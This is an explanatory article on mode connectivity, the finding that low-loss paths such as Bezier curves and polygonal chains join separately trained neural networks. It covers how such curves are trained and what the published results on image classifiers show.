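# Mode connectivity: low-loss Bezier curves between separately trained neural networks

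## Loss, minima and paths in weight space

Mode connectivity is the property that a continuous path through the space of possible weights usually joins two neural networks trained on the same task from different random weights. The two networks end up with very different weights, but the networks along the path perform about as well as the two at its ends. Two groups reported this independently in 2018. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, found paths as simple as a curve with one trained control point that bends it away from the straight line. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, found paths using a method from chemistry. Until then, researchers usually pictured good solutions as separate valleys with high ground between them.

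### Weights, loss and solutions

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier passes the pixels of a picture through a series of layers and outputs a probability for each possible label. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. This function is often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

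Training needs a score to improve. For n training examples, each with an input xᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ, the training loss of the weights w is

L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f_w(xᵢ)),

where f_w(xᵢ) is the network's output and ℓ measures how bad that output is. For classifiers ℓ is usually the cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A confident right answer costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a great deal. A network that spreads its probability evenly over ten labels scores ln 10, about 2.30, which is a useful number to keep in mind. Many experiments, including those of Garipov and colleagues, add a small penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Test loss is the same average over examples that training never used, and test error is the percentage of those examples for which the network's top-ranked label is wrong.

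Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers the training loss in small steps. At each step it draws a small random batch of examples, works out how the loss on that batch changes with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces that loss. After many thousands of steps the loss stops falling by much, and researchers call the weights at that stage a solution or a mode. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines a local minimum as a point with no lower loss anywhere in some small neighbourhood, and a global minimum as a point with no lower loss anywhere. The solutions that SGD reaches have low loss, which is enough for most purposes, but they need not be minima of either kind.

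A network's weights, listed in a fixed order, are the coordinates of one point. If there are only two weights, the point is a location on a map, and the loss is the height of the ground there. One of the networks that Draxler and colleagues studied has about a million weights, so each trained copy of it is a point in a space with about a million dimensions. The map helps intuition but also misleads, because a flat picture shows only two of those directions.

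### Why two training runs end at different points

Training starts from random weights, so two runs begin at different points in weight space. Each run also shuffles the training examples, so the two runs take steps based on different batches. The 2026 survey in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* lists further sources of randomness, including dropout (switching off random neurons during training), random alterations of the training images, and the hardware itself.

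Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a network up to a chosen moment, copied it, disturbed one copy slightly, and trained both copies to the end on identical batches with all other noise removed. Changing even a single weight early in training reliably led the copies to solutions with high loss on the straight line between them, but the same change later in training did not.

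### Paths, barriers and connected sets

A path from solution w₁ to solution w₂ is a continuous function φ(t), for t from 0 to 1, with φ(0) = w₁ and φ(1) = w₂. Each value of t gives a complete network with its own loss. The straight line is φ(t) = (1−t)w₁ + t·w₂. The barrier of a path is the highest loss along it minus the higher of its two end losses. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, instead subtracts the average of the two end losses, which makes little difference when those losses are similar.

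The sublevel set at a value c contains every weight setting whose loss is at most c. Two points in the set belong to the same connected component exactly when a path that stays inside the set joins them.

*Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems* (Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe, 2014) uses a network with two weights, y = w₁w₂x, where w₁ and w₂ are single numbers. The target output is 1 when x is 1, so the squared loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)². The loss is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1, which is a hyperbola with one branch where both weights are positive and another where both are negative.

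The straight line between the solutions (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) crosses a loss barrier. At its midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), the product w₁w₂ is 1.56 and the loss is about 0.32. However, a path along the branch of the hyperbola that joins the two solutions keeps the loss at zero. Every path between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) crosses a barrier, because w₁ has to change from positive to negative. Where w₁ is zero, the output is zero and the loss is 1. The sublevel set, which contains all weights with loss at most c, has two connected components when 0 ≤ c < 1, and they merge at c = 1. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the minima of linear networks like this one as a single continuous set, but in this smallest case the minima form two separate branches, each of them continuous.

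Two solutions are mode connected if some path between them has almost no barrier, which means that they lie in the same connected component of a sublevel set whose level c is barely above their losses. Linear mode connectivity is the special case in which the straight line between them has almost no barrier. Draxler and colleagues conjectured more broadly that all the weights with loss below a certain low threshold form one connected component.

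Connectedness also affects whether training can get trapped. Freeman and Bruna (2016) argue in *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization* that if all sublevel sets are connected, there can be no strict local minimum with an equally good or better point elsewhere. Every point near a strict local minimum has higher loss, so any path from it to the other point must first climb. The sublevel set at the minimum's loss would therefore have at least two pieces.

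### Many weight settings, one function

Some solutions are copies of each other in disguise. Consider a network with one input x and two ReLU neurons, A and B. Neuron A has incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 3; neuron B has incoming weight −1 and outgoing weight 5. The output is

f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x) + 5·ReLU(−x),

so f(1) = 6 and f(−1) = 5.

Swapping the two neurons, so that the one with weights −1 and 5 comes first, reorders the terms of the sum and leaves the function unchanged. But the list of weights (incoming first, then outgoing) changes from (2, −1, 3, 5) to (−1, 2, 5, 3), which is a different point in weight space. This permutation symmetry holds for any activation function that all the neurons of the layer share. A layer with d neurons has d! orderings, which is 3,628,800 for ten neurons, and the counts for different layers multiply. The example also shows why averaging weights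 can fail. The midpoint between the two copies is (0.5, 0.5, 4, 4), a network that outputs 4 for x = 1 and 0 for x = −1, while both original networks output 6 and 5.

The rescaling symmetry acts on one neuron at a time. Multiplying neuron A's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 makes its contribution 0.3·ReLU(20x), which is still 6 at x = 1. Any positive factor works, because ReLU(az) = a·ReLU(z) when a is positive. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that rescaling fails for activations without this property, such as the sigmoid and tanh. With a penalty on squared weights, rescaling by 10 preserves the outputs but raises the penalised loss, because the sum of squares of neuron A's two weights rises from 2² + 3² = 13 to about 400.

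In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) distinguish continuous symmetries such as rescaling from discrete ones such as permutation. As the scaling factor increases from 1 to 10, the weights trace a curve along which the network's function never changes, so each solution belongs to a connected set of solutions. Reordering the neurons only produces copies of a solution elsewhere in weight space, which leaves open whether any path joins them.

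The symmetries don't fully explain mode connectivity. Two symmetric copies of a network compute the same function and therefore get the same test images wrong, but Draxler and colleagues found that their separately trained networks shared at most 70% of their mistakes.

### The picture of separate valleys

In an early test, Goodfellow and colleagues trained the same network twice with different random seeds and measured the loss along the straight line between the two solutions. The loss rose between them, and each solution was a separate local minimum on that line. Results like this made solutions look isolated.

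Garipov and colleagues later measured the loss between larger networks. They trained two copies of VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each copy had a test error of about 7%. In the middle of the line between them, the error was 90%, the same as random guessing. Along the line, the training loss rose from 0.04 to 2.57, which is worse than the 2.30 of a network that gives every class the same probability. They also mapped the loss on the plane through three separately trained 164-layer networks and found three separate regions of low loss with high loss between them.

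Goodfellow and colleagues also followed the straight line from a network's random starting weights to its own final weights. The loss fell smoothly along this line, as if each run had descended into the valley below its starting point. *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, a 2020 re-test, found the same smooth descent on handwritten digits, but on larger modern tasks the loss stayed high until close to the final weights.

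The high loss between solutions is easy to reproduce, but it is weak evidence that they lie in isolated valleys. In the two-weight model, (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) have a barrier on the line between them but lie on the same zero-loss curve. Similarly, if a ring-shaped valley surrounds a hill, a straight line between opposite sides goes over the top, while a path along the valley floor never climbs. A plane is only slightly better evidence than a line, since it also leaves out almost every direction. Sun and colleagues state the two findings as a pair of conjectures. The first is that, within the plane through three solutions, every path from one to another has to climb. The second is that a different plane, through two of the same solutions and a suitably chosen third point, contains a path between them that does not climb.

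Papers use the word "basin" differently. Kwok and colleagues use it for a region where straight low-loss paths connect solutions. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports a high barrier on the line between two solutions and a Bezier curve that avoids it, and concludes that both solutions lie in the same basin, although they would not by Kwok and colleagues' usage.

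### Existence, shape and search

Statements that two solutions "are connected" or "are not connected" often conflate three questions: whether any low-loss path exists between them, whether one of a particular simple shape exists (such as a straight line or a quadratic Bezier curve), and whether a particular search finds one.

Finding a Bezier curve with low loss all along it proves that such a curve exists, and therefore that a low-loss path exists. In practice, though, researchers measure the loss only at sampled points. Garipov and colleagues checked 121 evenly spaced values of t on each curve, and Draxler and colleagues acknowledge that they have no bound on how steeply the loss might change between the points they sampled. These checks therefore can't rule out a narrow spike between samples, though one seems unlikely on a densely sampled path, and I know of no reason to expect one.

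Failing to find a low-loss path between two networks does not show that none exists, unless the path is restricted to a straight line. The two ends fix a straight line, so measuring the loss along it shows whether the loss stays low. For any other shape, the search has to place a bend in a space of millions of dimensions, and it may have looked in the wrong part of that space. The search that Draxler and colleagues used can get stuck on a path whose highest point is needlessly high, so it gives only an upper bound on the lowest possible barrier. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) connected separately trained image generators, and separately trained models that match images with captions, using a search that repeatedly moves the weights and then retrains them briefly. The loss stayed low when the retraining step used the optimiser Adam, but the search failed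 when SGD replaced Adam and everything else, including the networks at the ends, stayed the same.

A low-loss path may exist even when no path of a simpler shape has low loss. In the two-weight model, the straight segment between (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) has a barrier of 0.32, but a chain of two segments that bends at (1, 1) lowers it to about 0.016. Whether that counts as "almost no barrier" depends on the tolerance, and only the full curve brings it to zero. Proving that no low-loss path exists takes an argument that covers every possible path, like the one that w₁ must pass through zero.

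Finding a low-loss path between one pair of networks also does not show that every pair is connected. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) searched for paths between separately trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models). They repeated the experiment ten times with nearly identical results, and the loss stayed below 0.0015 along the paths. They conjecture from this that the whole low-loss region is connected. This is reasonable given the repeated success, though such a sample would miss solutions that ordinary training rarely reaches.

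### Which quantity stays flat

A path can be flat in loss but far from flat in error, or the reverse, because loss depends on the predicted probabilities while error depends only on which label ranks first. Researchers who report "constant performance" do not always specify which measure they mean.

Garipov and colleagues describe a path between two networks on which the training loss can rise without a matching rise in error. It applies to ReLU networks with n layers and no batch normalisation (a step that standardises the numbers passing between layers). Multiplying the weights of every layer by a positive number t below 1, and the constant terms of the i-th layer by tⁱ, multiplies all the final outputs by tⁿ. Their order stays the same, and so does the predicted label. The path shrinks the first network to zero in this way, then grows the second network from zero. Except at zero itself,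 the error is never higher than at the worse of the two ends. Near zero, however, the training loss on a ten-class task climbs towards 2.30, because outputs close to zero give nearly equal probabilities. Such a path exists between any two networks of this kind, good or bad, so flat accuracy alone is poor evidence about the loss landscape.

Error can also rise while the loss stays nearly flat. On the paths found by Draxler and colleagues, training and test loss both stayed essentially constant while test error rose slightly. Garipov and colleagues joined two Wide ResNets, another type of image classifier, with a chain of two straight segments. Training loss on the chain never exceeded 0.037, compared with 0.033 to 0.035 for single networks, but test error was about 4.5% at the ends and reached 10.38% in between.

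This is possible because the searches minimise training loss, and weights with low loss on the training examples need not have low loss on new ones. Tian and colleagues produced an extreme case by training a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. They used half of all possible sums for training and always kept a + b and b + a in the same half. Over ten runs the network fitted the training half while its accuracy on the other half stayed low, so training reached weights that were deep inside the low-loss region for the training half and well outside the region for the other half.

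## Finding a low-loss Bezier curve between two trained networks

Garipov and colleagues train a curve whose ends are fixed at the two solutions. A third point in weight space determines how the curve bends, and they move that point by SGD until the networks along the curve have low loss on the training examples.

### The curve and its control point

A quadratic Bezier curve from the solution w₁ to the solution w₂ is

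φ(t) = (1−t)²w₁ + 2t(1−t)θ + t²w₂, for t from 0 to 1.

The control point θ has one coordinate for every weight of the network, so it is itself a complete setting of the weights. The three coefficients are never negative and always add up to 1, so every network on the curve is a weighted average of w₁, θ and w₂. At t = 0.1 the coefficients are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. At t = 0.5 they are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so the curve does not pass through θ. Its middle lies halfway between θ and the midpoint of the straight line from w₁ to w₂.

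Izmailov, Garipov and Wilson point out in *Visualizing Mode Connectivity* that the whole curve lies in the plane through w₁, w₂ and θ. Moving θ therefore both reshapes the curve and rotates the plane it lies in.

The search starts with θ at the midpoint of the two solutions, (w₁ + w₂)/2. Putting this into the formula gives

φ(t) = (1−t)²w₁ + t(1−t)(w₁ + w₂) + t²w₂ = (1−t)w₁ + t·w₂,

so the initial curve is the straight line. Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, found that training was more stable from this start than from random weights or from the weights of the pretrained model. The start is still a bad one in terms of loss, because the networks in the middle of the straight line can be no better than untrained ones, and the first steps of the search have to repair them.

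### One step of the search

Each step works as follows.

1. Draw t uniformly at random between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the weights φ(t) from w₁, θ and w₂.
3. Run a batch of training examples through the network with those weights, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to them, as in ordinary training.
4. Multiply that gradient by 2t(1−t), and use the result to update θ. The solutions w₁ and w₂ never change.

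The factor in the last step comes from the chain rule. The j-th weight of the network φ(t) is (1−t)² times the j-th weight of w₁, plus 2t(1−t) times the j-th coordinate of θ, plus t² times the j-th weight of w₂. Raising the j-th coordinate of θ by a small amount ε raises the j-th weight of φ(t) by 2t(1−t)ε and leaves every other weight alone. The loss then changes by 2t(1−t)ε times its rate of change with respect to that one weight. Doing this for every coordinate gives

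∇_θ L(φ(t)) = 2t(1−t) · ∇L(φ(t)),

where ∇L(φ(t)) is the ordinary gradient at the network φ(t).

The factor 2t(1−t) is 0.5 in the middle of the curve, 0.18 at t = 0.1, about 0.02 at t = 0.01 and zero at the ends. The update moves θ by 2t(1−t) times an ordinary SGD step, and that shift in θ moves φ(t) by 2t(1−t) times as much. An update therefore moves the network in the middle of the curve a quarter as far as an ordinary SGD step would, and the network at t = 0.1 about 3% as far. The search can barely change the curve close to the two solutions, so it depends on the loss already being low around each one, at least in the direction in which the curve leaves.

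Over many steps, the procedure minimises the average loss over t:

ℓ(θ) = ∫₀¹ L(φ(t)) dt.

The distribution of t does not depend on θ, so the gradient of this average is the average of the gradients, and each step's gradient is an unbiased estimate of it. The estimate is noisy because it comes from one batch at one point on the curve. Some later papers reduce the noise by averaging over several values of t per step. Nganjimi, Soltan and colleagues (2025) use two values in *Improving Clinical Dataset Condensation with Mode Connectivity-based Trajectory Surrogates*, and Calatrava, Zhang and Wang (2026) use four in *SAM-on-the-Curve*.

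### A worked example with two weights

The two-weight model that Goodfellow and colleagues studied is small enough to work through by hand. We call its weights a and b here because w₁ and w₂ now stand for whole solutions. The loss is (ab − 1)², which is zero on the hyperbola ab = 1. For the solutions w₁ = (2, 0.5) and w₂ = (0.5, 2), θ starts at (1.25, 1.25).

Suppose the first draw is t = 0.5. The network there is (1.25, 1.25), where ab = 1.5625 and the loss is 0.316. The gradient of the loss at that point is (2(ab−1)b, 2(ab−1)a), or about (1.41, 1.41). Multiplying by 2t(1−t) = 0.5 gives the gradient with respect to θ, about (0.70, 0.70). A step with learning rate 0.1 moves θ to about (1.18, 1.18). The middle of the curve is now at about (1.215, 1.215), and the loss there has fallen to 0.226.

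Suppose the second draw is t = 0.1. The network there is about (1.84, 0.64), with a loss of only 0.029, and the factor is 0.18. The step lowers the first coordinate of θ by 0.004 and the second by 0.011. A draw of t = 0.9 would have swapped these two amounts. Over many steps the differences average out, and θ moves along the diagonal towards the origin.

When θ reaches (0.75, 0.75), the middle of the curve is at (1, 1), where the loss is exactly zero. At t = 0.25 the network is (1.4375, 0.6875), whose product is 0.988 and whose loss is about 0.00014. The formula for the whole curve is short. With u = 2t − 1,

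ab − 1 = −u²(1 − u²)/16,

so the loss is never higher than 1/4096, or about 0.00024, which it reaches near t = 0.15 and t = 0.85. The average loss over t is about 0.0001, compared with 0.169 on the straight line. The search would stop slightly short of this point. Among control points with equal coordinates, the average is lowest near (0.76, 0.76), where the highest loss on the curve is about 0.00012.

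No control point makes the loss zero all along the curve. Both weights on a Bezier curve are polynomials in t, and two polynomials can multiply to 1 for every t only if both are constant. The hyperbola itself joins the two solutions at zero loss, so the small remaining loss comes from restricting the path to a quadratic curve.

### Averaging over length and averaging over t

Garipov and colleagues first write down a different objective, the average loss per unit of length along the curve:

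ℓ̂(θ) = ∫₀¹ L(φ(t)) ‖φ′(t)‖ dt ÷ ∫₀¹ ‖φ′(t)‖ dt.

Here φ′(t) is the velocity with which the curve moves through weight space as t increases, and ‖φ′(t)‖ is its speed. The upper integral adds up the loss along the curve, weighting each short piece by its length, and the lower integral is the total length. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) explains that dividing by the length makes the result independent of how t runs along the curve. For example, if t is replaced by t², the curve still passes through the same networks in the same order, so the length average stays the same. The average over t changes, because half of all draws now fall on what used to be the first quarter of the range.

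The length average is the expected loss when t comes from the density q(t) = ‖φ′(t)‖ ÷ (total length). This density depends on θ, which is what makes SGD awkward. Moving θ changes the loss at each point, and it also changes how often each point comes up. The gradient therefore has two parts:

∇ℓ̂(θ) = E[∇_θ L(φ(t))] + E[L(φ(t)) · ∇_θ log q(t)], with t drawn from q.

The algorithm above already handles the gradient of the loss. The term ∇_θ log q(t) is harder because it contains the gradient of the total length, an integral over the whole curve that a single draw of t does not give. Garipov and colleagues describe the gradient of the length average as intractable for Bezier curves, and they optimise the average over t in all their experiments. "Intractable" is a little strong for a quadratic curve, whose length has an exact formula, so one could estimate the missing term, though this would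 take more code and add noise.

The velocity shows when the two averages agree. Differentiating the Bezier formula gives

φ′(t) = 2(1−t)(θ − w₁) + 2t(w₂ − θ).

The search starts with θ at the midpoint of w₁ and w₂. At this point, θ − w₁ and w₂ − θ both equal (w₂ − w₁)/2, so φ′(t) = w₂ − w₁ for every t. The speed is therefore constant, q(t) = 1 everywhere, and the two averages are equal.

Once θ leaves the line, the speed varies. Write d for half the difference between the solutions, (w₂ − w₁)/2, and h for the displacement of θ from their midpoint. The velocity becomes

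φ′(t) = 2d + 2(1−2t)h.

When θ is equally far from both solutions, h is perpendicular to d, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖φ′(t)‖² = 4‖d‖² + 4(1−2t)²‖h‖².

The speed is lowest at t = 0.5 and highest at the ends, so evenly spread draws of t fall closer together in the middle of the curve. Each unit of length there gets √(1 + ‖h‖²/‖d‖²) times as many draws as at the ends. This ratio is only 1.2 for θ = (0.75, 0.75) in the two-weight example, but it can be larger for real networks. Garipov and colleagues found a Bezier curve between two VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 that is 1.55 times as long as the straight line. If its control point is about equally far from both ends, h is about 2.2 times as long as d, and the middle gets about 2.4 times as many draws per unit length as the ends. This bias probably does no harm, since the loss on the initial straight line is usually worst around the middle.

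Garipov and colleagues computed both averages for their finished curves and found them nearly equal. For the Bezier curve between two 158-layer ResNets, for instance, they were 0.017 and 0.018. This is reassuring but close to automatic, because both objectives are weighted averages of the loss along the curve and can differ only if the loss varies.

### What a low average can hide

A curve can have a low average loss and still pass through very bad networks. Suppose the loss is 0.03 over 99% of the range of t and 2.30, the loss of random guessing among ten classes, over the remaining 1%. The average is about 0.053, which would be a decent loss for a single network, but the barrier is 2.27.

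The search minimises only the average loss along the curve, and it can do so without lowering the barrier. In the two-weight model, for example, no low-loss path joins the solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Moving θ from its starting point (0, 0) to (2, 2) reduces the average loss over t from 0.53 to 0.33, but the loss still reaches 1 at t ≈ 0.81, where both weights pass through zero. The average falls because the curve stays near the first solution for longer and then goes through zero more than twice as fast as the straight line, so fewer sampled values of t land where the loss is high.

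Calatrava and colleagues saw a milder version of this in practice. They connected two small vision transformers, which are image classifiers built from attention layers, using the standard search and a curve with two control points. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 87% at the ends and averaged 85.84% over the curve, but dropped to 76.40% at t = 0.5. They suspect that the two networks order their attention heads differently, but did not test this.

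Garipov and colleagues report the highest loss and error on their 121-point grid as well as the averages, because an average can hide a short stretch of high loss. The grid spacing is 1/120, so a bad stretch covering 1% of the range cannot fall between two points. In *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021) ran the search on a very large collection of networks and evaluated each curve at only five values of t. Any five points leave a gap of at least a sixth of the range. Using so few points is sensible for comparing thousands of networks, but it makes a flat result for any single pair less convincing.

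The search can also minimise other quantities. Sun and colleagues describe mode connectivity searches as looking for the path with the lowest "energy", which each method defines in its own way. The elastic band search of Draxler and colleagues tries to lower the highest loss along the path. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* keeps the quadratic Bezier curve but penalises differences from the loss at the starting solution, which targets flatness directly.

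The average over t also does not constrain the networks just beside the curve. Calatrava and colleagues found that the loss can rise by 0.69 within a distance of 0.05 in weight space from the middle of a standard curve between two ResNet-18 classifiers. A curve found by the original method may therefore have networks with higher loss close beside it, and the 121-point check would not reveal them. In the third step above, the search by Calatrava and colleagues instead computes the gradient a short distance from φ(t), in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and then applies the same kind of factor to update the control points. This reduced the rise at the middle to 0.36, but on the small vision transformer it made each epoch (one pass through the training examples) 5.6 times slower.

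### Polygonal chains and curves with more bends

The search works for any curve whose points are simple combinations of the solutions and the adjustable points. Garipov and colleagues also use a polygonal chain with one bend, which goes straight from w₁ to θ and then straight from θ to w₂:

φ(t) = 2(tθ + (0.5−t)w₁) for t up to 0.5,

φ(t) = 2((t−0.5)w₂ + (1−t)θ) for t from 0.5.

The algorithm is the same except that the gradient is now multiplied by 2t on the first segment and 2(1−t) on the second. At t = 0.5 this factor is 1 and φ(t) is θ, so a step there is an ordinary SGD step on the network θ.

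A polygonal chain with one bend has constant speed in t on each segment, equal to twice the segment's length. The average loss over the curve's length therefore equals the average over t whenever the two segments are equally long, however sharp the bend. If one segment is three times as long as the other, half of the sampled points still fall on the short one. Garipov and colleagues also found the average over t more stable to optimise for chains. *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* (2018) minimises the same average over t to connect networks trained with different settings, such as batch sizes or optimisers.

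In the two-weight example, moving the bend of the chain from (1, 1) to (0.96, 0.96) raises the loss slightly at the bend but lowers it along the segments, so the barrier falls from about 0.016 to about 0.007. The best Bezier curves have a barrier of around 0.0001 because the solutions in this example form a smooth curve.

More bends give the path more freedom. For n bends, call the points p₀ to pₙ₊₁, where p₀ and pₙ₊₁ are the two solutions and the rest are adjustable. The Bezier curve is

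φ(t) = Σᵢ C(n+1, i) tⁱ(1−t)ⁿ⁺¹⁻ⁱ pᵢ,

where C(n+1, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n+1. Each adjustable point receives the ordinary gradient multiplied by its own coefficient in this sum. With two bends the curve is cubic and the coefficients are 3t(1−t)² and 3t²(1−t). At t = 0.1 these are 0.243 and 0.027, so a step near the first solution moves the first control point nine times as far as the second. Calatrava and colleagues choose the cubic curve for this reason. A quadratic curve has one control point for both halves, so any change that helps the early part of the path also alters the late part.

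A polygonal chain with n bends has n+1 segments, each covering an equal share of the range of t. A training step at a given t adjusts only the bends at the ends of the segment containing t, so it leaves distant parts of the path unchanged.

Adding more bends to the curve seems to make little difference. Yang and colleagues repeated one set of experiments with a cubic curve instead of a quadratic one, and the pattern of which networks were well connected hardly changed. Each additional bend also takes up as much memory as another copy of the network.

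### Batch normalisation

Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which need separate treatment. Such a layer takes a number x computed by the network and outputs

γ(x − μ)/(σ + ε) + β,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of x, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are ordinary trained weights. During training the layer computes μ and σ from the current batch. For use on new examples, it relies on running averages of μ and σ that it gathered during training.

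A network in the middle of the curve has no such running averages, because nobody trained it at that point. Mixing the two solutions' stored values does not work. Suppose a neuron outputs x₁ in one solution and x₂ in the other, where x₁ and x₂ are independent inputs with standard deviation 1. Halfway along the straight line between the solutions, the neuron outputs (x₁ + x₂)/2, whose standard deviation is about 0.71. The average of the two stored values is 1, and dividing by 1 instead of 0.71 makes the normalised signal almost 30% too small, so the layers that follow receive inputs on the wrong scale.

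The search needs no special handling, because batch normalization layers use the statistics of the current batch. To test a finished curve, Garipov and colleagues make one additional pass over the data for each value of t to compute μ and σ for that network, so checking 121 points takes 121 additional passes. Calatrava and colleagues use less computation, with 100 forward passes per point on training data only. Skipping this step can produce a large barrier that is caused by the wrong statistics and is weak evidence about the weights.

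### What the search costs

Each step of the search adds two operations to an ordinary training step: forming φ(t) as a weighted sum of w₁, w₂ and θ, and multiplying the gradient by a single number. Both take time proportional to the number of weights, which is short compared with the time needed to run a batch through the network. Garipov and colleagues found that an epoch of the search usually takes less than 50% longer than an epoch of training one network. However, the search needs to hold all three sets of weights in memory at once.

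Connecting two networks takes roughly as much compute as training a third. Yang and colleagues train each curve for 50 epochs with a learning rate that starts at 0.01. Calatrava and colleagues train each ResNet-18 for 30 epochs and the curve between two of them for 50, and they train their vision transformer curves for 200. Even so, Yun, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Traversing Between Modes in Function Space for Fast Ensembling*, successfully fitted such curves between 50-layer ResNets on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs than CIFAR-10.

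Much shorter searches are possible on small problems. Nganjimi and colleagues took at most 300 steps to fit control points for small networks that make predictions from hospital records. This is about 1.4 epochs on their largest dataset and about 10 on their smallest. However, each of their curves runs from an untrained network to the trained version of the same network, as a smooth substitute for the path SGD took, so the loss is high at one end by design.

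### What the search can show

The control point has as many free coordinates as the network has weights. The optimiser builds the low-loss path, which could not be found just by inspecting the two solutions. Points on the path can have lower training loss than the solutions themselves. On the Bezier curve between two VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the lowest training loss is 0.028, compared with 0.04 at the ends.

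Low loss at the middle of a polygonal chain is unsurprising. The network at t = 0.5 is θ, and SGD with that many free weights can find a good network almost anywhere, so low loss there only means that θ is a third solution. But the same θ also has to give low loss at every other value of t, while w₁ and w₂ stay fixed. At t = 0.25, the chain passes through the even mixture of w₁ and θ, and for two separately trained networks such a mixture usually performs no better than guessing. A successful search has therefore found a solution that straight low-loss lines join to both w₁ and w₂. It is not obvious in advance that such a solution exists, since the straight line between w₁ and w₂ crosses a high barrier.

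The freedom of the search limits what one can infer about the shape of the low-loss region. Garipov and colleagues trained two chains between the same pair of VGG-16 networks, starting both from the midpoint and changing only the random seed. The bends ended up 29.6 apart, while the solutions were 50 apart. So there are many such paths, and the one the search returns depends on the order of the batches and the draws of t. Izmailov and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which Skorokhodov and Burtsev (2019) extended the method to search for planes in weight space where the loss surface resembles a chosen picture, and found one for every picture they tried. A pattern on a plane selected by an optimiser does exist there, but it is poor evidence about other planes, or about whether ordinary training would ever follow the route. The well-known images of a curved valley between two solutions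 show a real valley, but I would read them with the same caution because the plane was chosen to contain it.

A low-loss curve found by optimisation still shows that a low-loss path exists. Its barrier is an upper bound on the lowest barrier any path could have, and the bound can be loose. The best quadratic curve may have a higher barrier than the best path of any shape, as in the hyperbola example. SGD may stop before it reaches the best control point. The search also minimises average loss, so even a perfect optimiser could return a curve with a slightly higher peak than necessary.

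A failed search is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues found that the barrier on the trained curve stayed high when the networks were small or the training labels were of poor quality, and they take this as a sign that such solutions are poorly connected. Their results changed little across learning rates of 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 or with the extra bend, so a badly tuned search is an unlikely explanation. Low-loss paths that need many more bends may still exist. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) builds a path from many intermediate points, each optimised for a limited time with small local updates. With tuned settings, the training loss stays below 0.006 along a path between ResNet-18 classifiers. The paper also notes that the loss at those points depends on how much computation each one receives, whereas ordinary training can run until its loss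 is almost zero. Part of any measured barrier may therefore be due to limited computation in the search, and a small barrier can shrink further with more training.

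## Curves between image classifiers trained from different random starts

Garipov and colleagues tested the search on image classifiers of several designs. For each design, they trained two networks with identical settings from different random weights, then joined them with a straight line, a quadratic Bezier curve and a polygonal chain with one bend. The main datasets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Both have the same number of training photographs, but CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of 10, so random guessing gives an error of 99% instead of 90%.

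### How flat the curves are

For each path, the table gives the highest test error, in percent, among the 121 networks that Garipov and colleagues measured along that path.

| Network | Dataset | The two ends | Worst on the line | Worst on the Bezier curve | Worst on the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 12.3–12.4 | 88.3 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 6.87–7.01 | 90.0 | 7.01 | 7.28 |
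| ResNet-158 | CIFAR-10 | 5.56–5.74 | 80.0 | 6.24 | 7.35 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 4.49–4.56 | 66.6 | 4.83 | 10.38 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | 29.4–29.9 | 99.0 | 31.2 | 30.9 |
| ResNet-164 | CIFAR-100 | 24.4 | 98.8 | 26.1 | 26.1 |

The clearest result is for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, where no network on the Bezier curve performs worse than the worse of its two endpoints. The average error along the curve is 6.77%, slightly lower than the error at either endpoint.

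"Nearly constant" describes the other rows less accurately. Error along the ResNet-164 curve peaks 1.7 percentage points above the error at its ends and averages about 0.6 points above it. Repeated training runs of a closely related 164-layer network on CIFAR-100 differ by about 0.4 points, so the peak is a real rise in error. It is still tiny compared with the rise along the straight line, where the worst network does no better than guessing.

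The training loss, which the search minimises, is flatter along the Bezier curves than the test error. For the six-layer network and for VGG-16 on both datasets, the highest training loss on the curve equals the loss at the worse endpoint, to the reported precision. The largest barrier on the table's six Bezier curves is 0.018, for ResNet-164. The barriers on the corresponding straight lines range from about 2.2 to 5.5.

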